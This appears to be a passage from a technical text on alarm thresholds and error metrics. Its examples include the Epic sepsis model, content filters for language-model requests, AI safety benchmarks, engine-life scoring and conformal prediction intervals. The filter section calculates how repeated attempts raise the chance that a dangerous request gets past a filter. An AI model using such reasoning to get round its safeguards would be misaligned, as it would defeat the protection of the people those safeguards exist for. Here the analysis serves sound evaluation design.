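A harder objection is that the two errors harm different people. A miss harms the patient whose sepsis goes undetected. False alarms take nurses' attention away from other patients and lead to some people getting antibiotics they don't need. Adding up all the harms allows many small ones to outweigh one death, which some people reject on principle. Every threshold involves some such trade, but this does not show that the trade is fair. Setting separate limits on misses and false alarms, and reporting results for each affected group, shows how the harm is distributed but does not settle who should decide the distribution.

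The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight. In a hospital, the fiftieth false alarm of a shift does more harm than the first, because by then staff have begun to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones. A cap on the number of alarms per shift accounts for this better than a fixed weight per alarm.

If nobody knows the costs when a device goes on sale, Haimerl and Reich suggest that its maker could collect the data while the device is in use. That is realistic, but the threshold used for the first patients will be based on a guess, so the maker should choose a cautious one and say in advance when it will review the threshold.

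### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented case of a poorly performing alarm is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released in 2018. The model scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that it ranked patients by risk with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

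AUROC does not measure how many alarms staff will get. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the threshold the hospital had chosen from Epic's suggested range, the model had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alarm for 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 160 false alarms.

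The alarm's precision was 12%, and about 5.4% of the patients it did not flag had sepsis. It was therefore worth using only if a miss was between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio was lower, the hospital would have done better without the alarm, and if it was higher, by checking every patient.

Even that narrow range is too generous, because it counts every correct alarm as useful. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients the model flagged. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis triggered an alarm and had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alarm in 38 was useful.

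The same problem explains much of the gap between the two AUROC values. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers removed the scores from after a clinician had acted. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but 60 of those alarms come after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Its recall is 80% over the whole stay, but 20% if only alarms early enough to change the treatment are counted.

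Late scores are also easier to get right. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record from which the model calculates its score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study that measured this effect in 77,000 adult patients. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores included, 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

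According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the 2021 findings and replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, which addresses the complaint about alarm fatigue. But it would also have lowered recall, which was already only 33%, and so worsened the other problem critics raised, missed patients.

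### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune using their own patients' data. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

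The new version also did well on the test the first one had failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the hospital system.

False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that recall was 60%, and found a precision of 13% to 26%, measured per hospital visit. They also treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next 12 hours, and found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each correct one.

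The threshold that gave 60% recall ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from a neighbour could get a very different recall than it expected. Wong and colleagues also left patients who developed sepsis in the first hour out of the recall calculation, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

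How evaluators count has an even larger effect in Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they took one score per stay from the version of the model without local tuning, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each correct one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alarms rose to 24 for each correct one.

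Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay figure is biased upwards. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it does not count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, against almost seven days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on choices such as the length of the prediction window.

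Hospitals often mute repeat alarms for a few hours to protect their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silenced the later, correct one for the same patient. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting greatly reduced the number of alarms but did not make them more accurate. A test of the model alone would have shown neither effect, so the acceptance test has to include the muting rule.

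Measured performance also depends on how the dangerous event is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Across three official definitions, the share of the 198,494 visits that involved sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest precision, because it also had the fewest cases.

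Dutta and colleagues report results at several thresholds, including one that balances recall against specificity. For the broadest definition of sepsis, this threshold was a score of 9, which gave a recall of 82% and a precision of 11%. Staff would therefore have to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. If "balancing" means maximising the sum of recall and specificity, as it usually does, the rule weights a miss about 33 times as heavily as a false alarm. With the narrowest definition, the same rule would weight a miss 83 times as heavily. These ratios follow from how common sepsis is under each definition rather than from a clinician's choice.

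In decision curves, the model had a higher net benefit under two of the definitions than under the third, which is designed for public-health statistics. A score of 60 from this model does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital cannot enter p* as its alarm setting without first converting the scores.

| Evaluation | What counts as one case | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, University of Michigan | Hospital stay | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
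| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | Hospital visit | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | Each score, next 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 22–42% | 3–5% |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues | Hospital stay | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | Hospital visit, broadest definition | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The second version is clearly better than the first, but the studies' main definition of sepsis requires that a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the alarms saved lives. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, recommends reporting recall and precision at the alarm thresholds that clinicians would use, in addition to AUROC. The Epic results support that advice and suggest also reporting what counts as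 one case and whether the alarm came before the clinician had acted.

### Filters for language-model requests

Companies that run language models use filters to flag dangerous requests, such as those asking for help building a weapon. They block a request or send it to a reviewer if the filter's score exceeds the decision threshold. Dangerous requests are far rarer than sepsis, so even a tiny false-alarm rate affects many harmless users.

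Developers can choose the alarm threshold by fixing the false-alarm rate first. They decide what rate the service can tolerate, say 0.1%, and run the filter on a large set of ordinary requests. Then they set the threshold so that only 0.1% of those requests score above it. They report the filter's recall at that threshold on a separate set of dangerous requests. Two filters' recall figures are comparable only if their false-alarm rates are the same, because flagging more requests can raise either filter's recall.

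Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If reviewers spend five minutes on each false alarm, they need more than 800 hours. If the service blocks the requests automatically, 10,000 people with legitimate questions get no answer. On average, blocking is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous request through is more than about 111 times as harmful as refusing a harmless one. Most people would agree that helping with a weapon that could kill thousands is that much worse, but they wouldn't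 say the same about answering a request that is merely rude, so a service needs different thresholds for different dangers.

A second check can also improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier is run only on the 10,090 flagged requests, and it clears 99% of the harmless ones and still flags 95% of the dangerous ones. About 100 false alarms and 85 or 86 hits remain. Recall falls from 90% to about 86%, but almost half of the alarms are now correct.

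These figures count single requests, and a person can send many. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep that chance at 1% over 100 attempts, the miss rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%. As with the pedestrian detector, clustered misses change the result. If the filter always misses the same 1% of topics and always catches the rest, someone who asks about one topic 100 times still has only a 1% chance of getting past it. Evaluators can test repeated attempts directly to find out which case is closer to the truth.

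The result also depends on how the service reacts. If it blocks each flagged request and does nothing else, the 63% applies. If it suspends the account at the first alarm, a dangerous request gets through only if the filter misses the first one, which has a 1% chance of happening. But suspension makes false alarms much worse. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 20 requests a day would trigger about seven false alarms a year and lose their account at the first. An acceptance criterion for a filter therefore has to state whether it counts requests, conversations or users, and what the service does after an alarm.

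### What AI safety benchmarks count

Standard tests of language models rarely include this kind of detail. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The other 22 base it on the researchers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

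A pass/fail rate that leaves out severity weights every failure equally, as accuracy does. Yu and colleagues also criticise researchers who call such a rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, and recommend calling it an observed frequency. The rate is the share of failures on one set of prompts, and it would equal the probability in use only if real users sent the same mix. 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, so they cannot measure how often a model fails over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends, but the pattern would hold even with a fair number of coding errors.

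To connect a benchmark result to risk, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates look similar, but hateful requests were also almost three times as common, so the estimated failure rate was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to recognise as those of real users, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out severity, and one failure on self-harm may well do more damage than seven on hateful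 text.

In another example, Yu and colleagues do include a cost by estimating what a medium-sized service might pay each year because its model reproduces copyrighted text. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to cause such a failure (1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and typical damages of about $31,600. This gives roughly $10,000 a year. With damages of $2.9 million, their severe case, the result is more than $1 million. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a company could not tell from the benchmark score alone which cost to prepare for.

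Yu and colleagues' own trial benchmark covers conversations in which US teenagers ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. Yu and colleagues still estimate that the potential harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use it. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations, and on a language model's grades, which matched an expert's exactly in 77% of 30 sampled answers. Yu and colleagues present the estimate as a way to set priorities, not as a count of people harmed.

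## Metrics for numerical predictions and what each leaves out

Evaluators can count an alarm's errors, but for a component that estimates a distance, a dose or the remaining life of an engine, they have to summarise how large the errors are. They start from the error in each case:

e = estimate − true value

The sign of the error shows whether the prediction is too high or too low. If a car's camera model overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the error is positive and the car brakes too late. If the model underestimates the distance, the error is negative and the car brakes early, which is usually less dangerous.

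### Two models that estimate distance

Suppose two models estimate the distance to an obstacle in ten test cases, at true distances of 10 m, 20 m and so on up to 100 m. Model A's estimate is always 2 m short. Model B is exact nine times, but at 50 m it puts the obstacle 5 m too far away. With n cases and true values y, the usual averages are:

mean error (bias) = Σe / n

mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|e| / n

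root mean squared error (RMSE) = √(Σe² / n)

mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = 100% × Σ(|e| / y) / n

Evaluators also use error quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the error size that 90% of the errors do not exceed. The maximum error is the largest error in the test.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | −2 m | +0.5 m |
| MAE | 2 m | 0.5 m |
| RMSE | 2 m | 1.58 m |
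| MAPE | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 90th percentile of error size | 2 m | 0 m |
| Maximum error size | 2 m | 5 m |

Model B has the better value in every row but the last. If the car makes one estimate and plans to stop 3 m before the obstacle, with Model A it always stops 5 m short. With Model B it stops 3 m short nine times, and the tenth time it aims for a point 2 m beyond the obstacle and hits it. Adding 2 m to every estimate would make Model A exact, but correcting Model B requires finding out what went wrong at 50 m.

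MAE, RMSE and MAPE do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If Model B had placed the obstacle 5 m too close instead of too far away, all three would be the same, but there would be no collision. The mean error keeps the sign, but opposite errors cancel. A model that places obstacles 10 m too far away in half the cases and 10 m too close in the other half has a mean error of zero.

Averages also dilute rare errors. RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE because it squares them, but one error of 5 m in 10,000 otherwise exact estimates still gives an RMSE of only 5 cm. A percentile misses errors rarer than its cut-off, which is why Model B's 90th percentile is zero. The maximum error reveals the dangerous case, but it never falls as a team adds test cases, so a team that tests less tends to get a lower maximum. A single wrong label can also determine the result.

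### Where and when the errors fall

Model B's MAE and RMSE would be the same whether its error came at 10 m or at 100 m. A real car would have time to make more estimates and correct itself at 100 m, but not at 10 m. MAPE reflects some of this difference, since it would be 5% at 10 m and 0.5% at 100 m. Reporting the errors separately for each range of distances is clearer.

The timing of an estimate can matter as much as the size of its error. Suppose a model measures the distance to an obstacle perfectly but takes 0.2 seconds to do it. A car approaching the obstacle at 20 m/s is 4 m closer by the time the estimate arrives, so every estimate is 4 m too high. A test that compares each estimate with the true distance when its image was taken would find no error.

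The order of the errors matters too. A model that overestimates distance by 5 m in ten of 100 images and is exact in the rest has an MAE of 0.5 m. If the car averages its estimates over five images and the errors are evenly spaced, averaging reduces each error to 1 m. If all ten errors come in a row, the averaged estimate is 5 m too far for six images, or 0.6 seconds at ten images a second.

### R-squared and the spread of the test data

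R-squared compares a model's errors with the spread of the true values around their mean, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σe² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. In the example, Model A scores 0.995 and Model B 0.997. If the ten obstacles had been at 1 m intervals from 41 m to 50 m, and both models had made the same errors, Model A would have scored 0.52 and Model B 0.70.

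| Test distances | Σ(y − ȳ)² | R² of Model A | R² of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 50 m | 82.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 10 to 100 m | 8,250 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

A developer can get an R-squared above 0.99 just by testing over a wider range of distances. R-squared is useful for comparing models on the same data, but it makes a poor acceptance threshold because whether a car stops in time depends on the error in metres, not on how varied the test distances were.

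### Which answer each average rewards

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one answer. Suppose a figure in a camera image has a 30% chance of being a child 20 m away and a 70% chance of being an adult 30 m away. The model has to output one distance, and the best choice depends on the metric.

Squared error, and so RMSE, rewards the mean of the possible values, which is 27 m, although nobody can be standing there. Absolute error rewards the median, which is 30 m. If the figure is the child, both answers are too far by more than the 3 m safety margin. Quantile loss charges different prices for the two directions:

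loss = (1 − τ) × e if the estimate is too high

loss = τ × |e| if the estimate is too low

Pinball loss is lowest on average when the prediction is the τ-quantile, the value that the truth falls below with probability τ. At τ = 0.05, each metre the prediction is too far is penalised 19 times as heavily as a metre too close, and the best prediction is 20 m. A team can derive τ from the penalties it assigns to the two errors, much as it derives a decision threshold, by dividing the penalty for a metre too close by the sum of the two penalties.

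*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out these pairings and shows what happens when people ignore them. It compares three forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always forecasts the true mean for the day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist, who knows nothing about the day, has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a percentage error about 18 times smaller than the statistician's.

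The statistician loses on absolute error because she reports means, whereas medians minimize expected absolute error. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge who reports medians gets a lower absolute error, 0.86. Percentage error favors predictions that are too low, because dividing by the true value gives more weight to cases where that value is small. Underestimating is safe for the distance to an obstacle but dangerous for the speed of an approaching car.

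Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the metric in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a given quantile, and scoring it with a metric that matches. For a braking system, the second option would change "estimate the distance" to something like "output the distance for which there is a 5% chance that the obstacle is closer". Developers could then train the model to predict that quantity, and evaluators could check whether it does.

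### NASA's engine-life challenge

Quantile loss grows in proportion to the error. In some applications a large error is far worse than several small ones, and a metric can penalise large errors disproportionately while still distinguishing predictions that are too high from those that are too low. The best-known example comes from a 2008 competition in which entrants used 21 sensor readings per flight to predict how many more flights, or cycles, a simulated aircraft engine could complete before reaching a limit for safe operation. The organisers told entrants in the announcement, NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, that it was better to predict failure too soon than too late.

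If d is the predicted life minus the true life, each engine adds a penalty to the total:

penalty = exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0 (early)

penalty = exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0 (late)

A prediction 20 cycles late therefore costs e² − 1, or 6.39, and one 20 cycles early costs e^(20/13) − 1, or 3.66.

| Size of error | Penalty if early | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 20 cycles | 3.66 | 6.39 |
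| 50 cycles | 46 | 147 |
| 100 cycles | 2,190 | 22,025 |

The two constants give a late error the same penalty as an early one that is 30% larger, so 20 cycles late scores the same as 26 cycles early. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) designed the challenge and describe it in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. They say that users can tune the constants, but they do not derive the 30% from the costs of a failed engine and an unnecessary overhaul. They also note that a user may not want cautious predictions at all where a failure threatens no lives and early maintenance is expensive.

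Their paper also swaps the constants, printing 10 for early errors and 13 for late ones, which contradicts its own text. The version above is from the organisers' question page for entrants, PHM Challenge (2008). Two recent papers contain similar errors. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), which calls the score a de facto standard, prints the right formula but describes underestimates as late. The formula printed in *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025) gives a prediction 20 cycles late a penalty of −0.79, so being late improves the total. These errors may be in the text and not in the code, but anyone who borrows an asymmetric score should first test it on one early and one late error.

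### Objections to the engine-life score

Later users most often object that one bad prediction can dominate the total. *Temporal Convolutional Memory Networks for Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Industrial Machinery* (2018) and *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Temporal Deep Degradation Network for Complex Machinery* (2022) both report RMSE alongside the score for this reason. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, Ramasso and Saxena report that the team that came ninth in the final round had a total of 22,756 for 435 engines. Predicting a single engine's failure 100 cycles late would add almost that much.

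A safety metric should react strongly to a single very late prediction, so the designers partly wanted this sensitivity to outliers. The exponential curve is harder to defend, because it penalizes a prediction that is 100 cycles late about 150 times as much as one that is 50 cycles late. If the airline has scheduled no inspection in between, the engine passes its safety limit in both cases.

The total also grows with the number of engines. *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only on the same test set, but still lists them, following the field's tradition. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) divides the total by the number of engines, but the result still depends on the mix of engines. In the 2008 final, for example, the organisers widened the range of remaining lives from 10–150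 cycles to 6–190 without telling the entrants.

The score also changed how entrants built their models. Ramasso and Saxena report that the winning team capped its longest predictions to reduce the risk of late penalties. A cap is a reasonable precaution, but it guarantees early predictions for engines whose remaining life exceeds it. If a model never predicts more than 125 cycles, an engine with 190 cycles left adds a penalty of at least 147, the same as for a prediction 50 cycles late.

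This can defeat the purpose of the score. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (Adeel, 2026) tested models with a 125-cycle cap on 259 engines from the same simulator, 57 of which had more than 125 cycles left. Adjusting one model's sensor readings for flight conditions improved its RMSE from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles but worsened its score from 12,616 to 13,289. Chance could explain the difference in score, although the score also worsened in eight of ten repetitions with different random seeds. Early errors made up about 95% of the penalty and all of the increase, while the penalty for late errors fell slightly, from 693 to 687. A team that judged the two versions by the total would have rejected the adjustment because of errors on the safe side. Reporting the early and late penalties separately would have avoided this.

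Entrants' ranks also depend on the metric. In the 2008 final, the runner-up had a lower MAE than the winner (15.4 cycles against 16.2). Ramasso and Saxena conclude that there may be no universal metric and that users should choose one for their application. Saxena and colleagues suggested giving more weight to engines near the end of their lives, where accuracy matters most.

*SARNet* (2025) describes a different asymmetric score, used in a 2012 competition. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that overestimates the remaining life by 5% or underestimates it by 20% scores 0.5. No single prediction can dominate the average, because every score is between 0 and 1. But a prediction that is 50% too long scores only about 0.001, so the metric barely distinguishes it from one that is 200% too long.

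### Prediction intervals

None of these metrics helps the rest of the system judge how far off today's estimate might be. For that, a component can output a prediction interval, such as "between 37 and 43 m". Evaluators measure two properties of such intervals:

coverage = share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval

mean width = average of (upper limit − lower limit)

Neither is enough alone. An interval from zero to infinity has full coverage, and an interval of no width is as narrow as possible.

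Coverage and interval length together can still mislead, and *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that shorter intervals are not always better. Suppose a car makes 10% of its predictions in fog. One method gives intervals of ±2 m that cover 90% of cases both in fog and in clear weather. Another gives intervals of ±1 m that cover every case in clear weather and none in fog. Both methods have 90% coverage overall, so the second scores better on the two metrics because its intervals are half as wide, even though it fails in fog.

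Coverage also doesn't measure the direction of errors. In the 10% of cases that a 90% interval misses, the obstacle could always be nearer than the lower limit, or always farther than the upper limit. If only one direction is dangerous, a one-sided limit is a better choice, such as a lower limit that the obstacle's distance meets or exceeds in 90% of cases.

### How conformal prediction sets the width

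Classical statistics can derive an interval by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty, warns that such intervals can be too narrow and lead to bad decisions. Conformal prediction avoids the assumption by taking the width from errors the model has actually made. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Developers train the model on one set of data and keep a separate calibration set of n cases.
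2. They run the model on the calibration set and sort the sizes of its errors.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, they take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest.
4. They add this error to each new estimate, and subtract it, to get the limits. If the 90th smallest error is 2.4 m, an estimate of 40 m becomes an interval from 37.6 to 42.4 m.

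The method guarantees that

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even for a bad model, whose intervals will be wide. The only condition is that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. Video can easily break this condition. Neighbouring images from one drive are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide little information about the errors on the next drive.

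High targets require a lot of data. The position in step 3 exists only if n is at least (1 − α)/α, so a target of 99% requires at least 99 calibration cases, 99.9% requires 999, and a failure rate of one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer cases, only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains that the coverage from any one set is random. If many teams calibrated with 99 cases each for a target of 90%, their true coverage would typically vary by about 3 percentage points either way, and nearly half would end up below 90%. With 999 cases, the variation shrinks to about 1 point. A team that needs at least 90% from its own component therefore has to set a target above 90%.

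### Coverage in each operating condition

The guarantee's most important limit for safety is that it also averages over inputs. Suppose 80% of a car's trips are by day, with 95% coverage, and 20% are at night, with 70% coverage. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but at night the true distance lies outside the interval 30% of the time. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage can be poor for unusual groups, which are likely to be the ones people worry about most. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the range of the calibration data, so it no longer holds when a component is used outside its operating conditions.

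The simple method makes this worse by giving every case an interval of the same width, as *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) observes. The intervals are then too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. A safety engineer would prefer conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for every possible input. No method can provide that in a useful form without assumptions about the data. Exactly the same input almost never occurs twice, so there are no past errors from which to calculate its interval.

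Recent methods use approximations. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) describes a method that tries to come close to the shortest interval one could choose knowing the true distribution for each input, while keeping the average coverage guarantee. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* describes methods that use a model's full predicted distribution, so that the interval widens where the model is less certain. With enough data, their coverage approaches the target for each input, but nobody can say in advance how much data a given component needs.

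*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces metrics for how far a method falls short of conditional coverage and reports that they are less likely to mislead than earlier ones. It also compares several conformal methods on real data. The software is public, so a team can run the same check on its own component.

If the conditions that matter are few and known in advance, such as day, night, rain and fog, a team can calibrate for each one separately. That restores the guarantee within each condition, as long as its calibration cases resemble those in operation. Separate calibration requires more data. With a 99% target, each of the four conditions needs at least 99 calibration cases, and fog may be so rare that collecting its cases takes longer than collecting all the others. The guarantee still averages over all cases within a condition, so the intervals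 for "night" could be reliable on lit streets but not on dark ones.

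## Turning a numerical error into a pass or a fail

Many systems act on a number only when it crosses a limit. A car brakes if an obstacle is closer than 30 m, and a person with diabetes eats sugar if their blood glucose falls below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). Safety then depends on whether the estimate falls on the same side of the limit as the true value, which the size of the error does not show. If an obstacle is 29 m away and the component estimates 31 m, an error of 2 m keeps the car from braking. If the obstacle is 80 m away and the component estimates 60 m, the error is ten times as large, but the car is still right not to brake.

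### Classifier, regressor or distribution

Developers can build such a component in three ways. They can train a classifier to report whether the obstacle is within 30 m. They can train a regressor to estimate the distance, then compare the estimate with 30 m. Or they can train a model to output a probability for every possible distance, and have the car brake when the probability that the obstacle is closer than 30 m is high enough.

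A classifier is trained on exactly the question the system has to answer, but its training labels leave out how far each obstacle was from the limit. An obstacle at 29.9 m gets the same label as one at 5 m, and the opposite label to one at 30.1 m. If the reference measurements are off by half a metre, many labels near the limit are wrong. The classifier's scores also leave out the distance from the limit. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5 of 100 obstacles inside the limit, the first at about 29 m and the second at about 8 m. Both have a recall of 95%, but the car has more images in which to detect an obstacle at 29 m, whereas it may hit one at 8 m. The team also has to retrain the classifier if the limit changes, for example because a wet road requires braking from 45 m.

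A regressor outputs the distance itself, so the team can move the limit without retraining. But training usually minimises the average error over all distances, so the model may improve at 90 m, where accuracy doesn't affect the decision to brake, while getting worse at 30 m. An unbiased estimate also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, the component places an obstacle at 29 m beyond the 30 m limit 31% of the time. The usual remedy is a margin. If the car brakes whenever the estimate is below 34 m, it misses that obstacle only 0.6% of the time, but it also brakes for 69% of obstacles at 33 m. A fixed margin suits only one level of uncertainty. If fog raises the standard deviation to 6 m, the car misses the obstacle at 29 m 20% of the time with the same margin.

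A predicted distribution lets the margin vary with the uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate of the distance to an obstacle is 36 m. In clear weather, with a standard deviation of 2 m, the probability that the obstacle is within 30 m is about 0.1%. In fog, where the spread is wider, it is 16%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when this probability exceeds 5%, so it brakes in fog but not in clear weather. A regressor that predicts only the distance would output 36 m in both cases. However, the decision depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to learn and check. If the model wrongly assumes its clear-weather spread in fog, the car does not brake, and the output gives no sign of the error.

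| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the limit | The side of the limit, often with a probability | How far the case is from the limit; any other limit |
| Regressor, limit applied afterwards | The distance, for any limit | How uncertain each estimate is |
| Predicted distribution | Distance and uncertainty, for any limit | Simplicity; it needs more data and a calibration test near the limit |

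A distribution is the best choice when uncertainty varies a lot between cases and the team can test the probabilities. A classifier is adequate if the limit is fixed, the labels near the limit are reliable and the system needs nothing else from the component. For most other uses, a regressor with a margin is easier to check.

Evaluators can count misses and false alarms at the limit whichever of the three designs is used. They can also report how far inside the limit each miss was, but only if the test set includes the true distances and not just the labels "near" and "far".

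### Tolerance bands

If the system uses the number itself, for example to decide how hard to brake, there may be no single limit to test. Engineers can work out a tolerance band, which is the range of error that the rest of the system can absorb without harm. Suppose a car plans to stop 3 m before an obstacle, and its brakes can add up to 1 m to the stopping distance. The car can absorb an overestimate of 2 m in the distance to the obstacle. If it can absorb an underestimate of 10 m before early braking endangers the traffic behind, the band runs from −10 m to +2 m. The safety indicator is the share of estimates whose error falls within the band.

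A band discards the size of the errors outside it, so an overestimate of 2.1 m counts the same as one of 20 m. The 2003 version of ISO 15197, the international standard for blood glucose meters, let 5% of readings fall outside its band by any amount, and critics objected that this allowed too many large, medically unacceptable errors. The 2013 version also required 99% of readings to fall in the two mildest zones of an error grid, a chart that rates errors by the harm they could do.

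### How clinicians drew the glucose error grids

People with diabetes use insulin to lower their glucose, and too much of it can make them lose consciousness or die. The harm from a wrong glucose reading depends on the treatment it prompts. When a meter reads 30 mg/dL too high, a patient whose true value is 50 mg/dL sees 80 and may leave a dangerous low untreated, while a patient whose true value is 250 sees 280 and takes slightly too much insulin.

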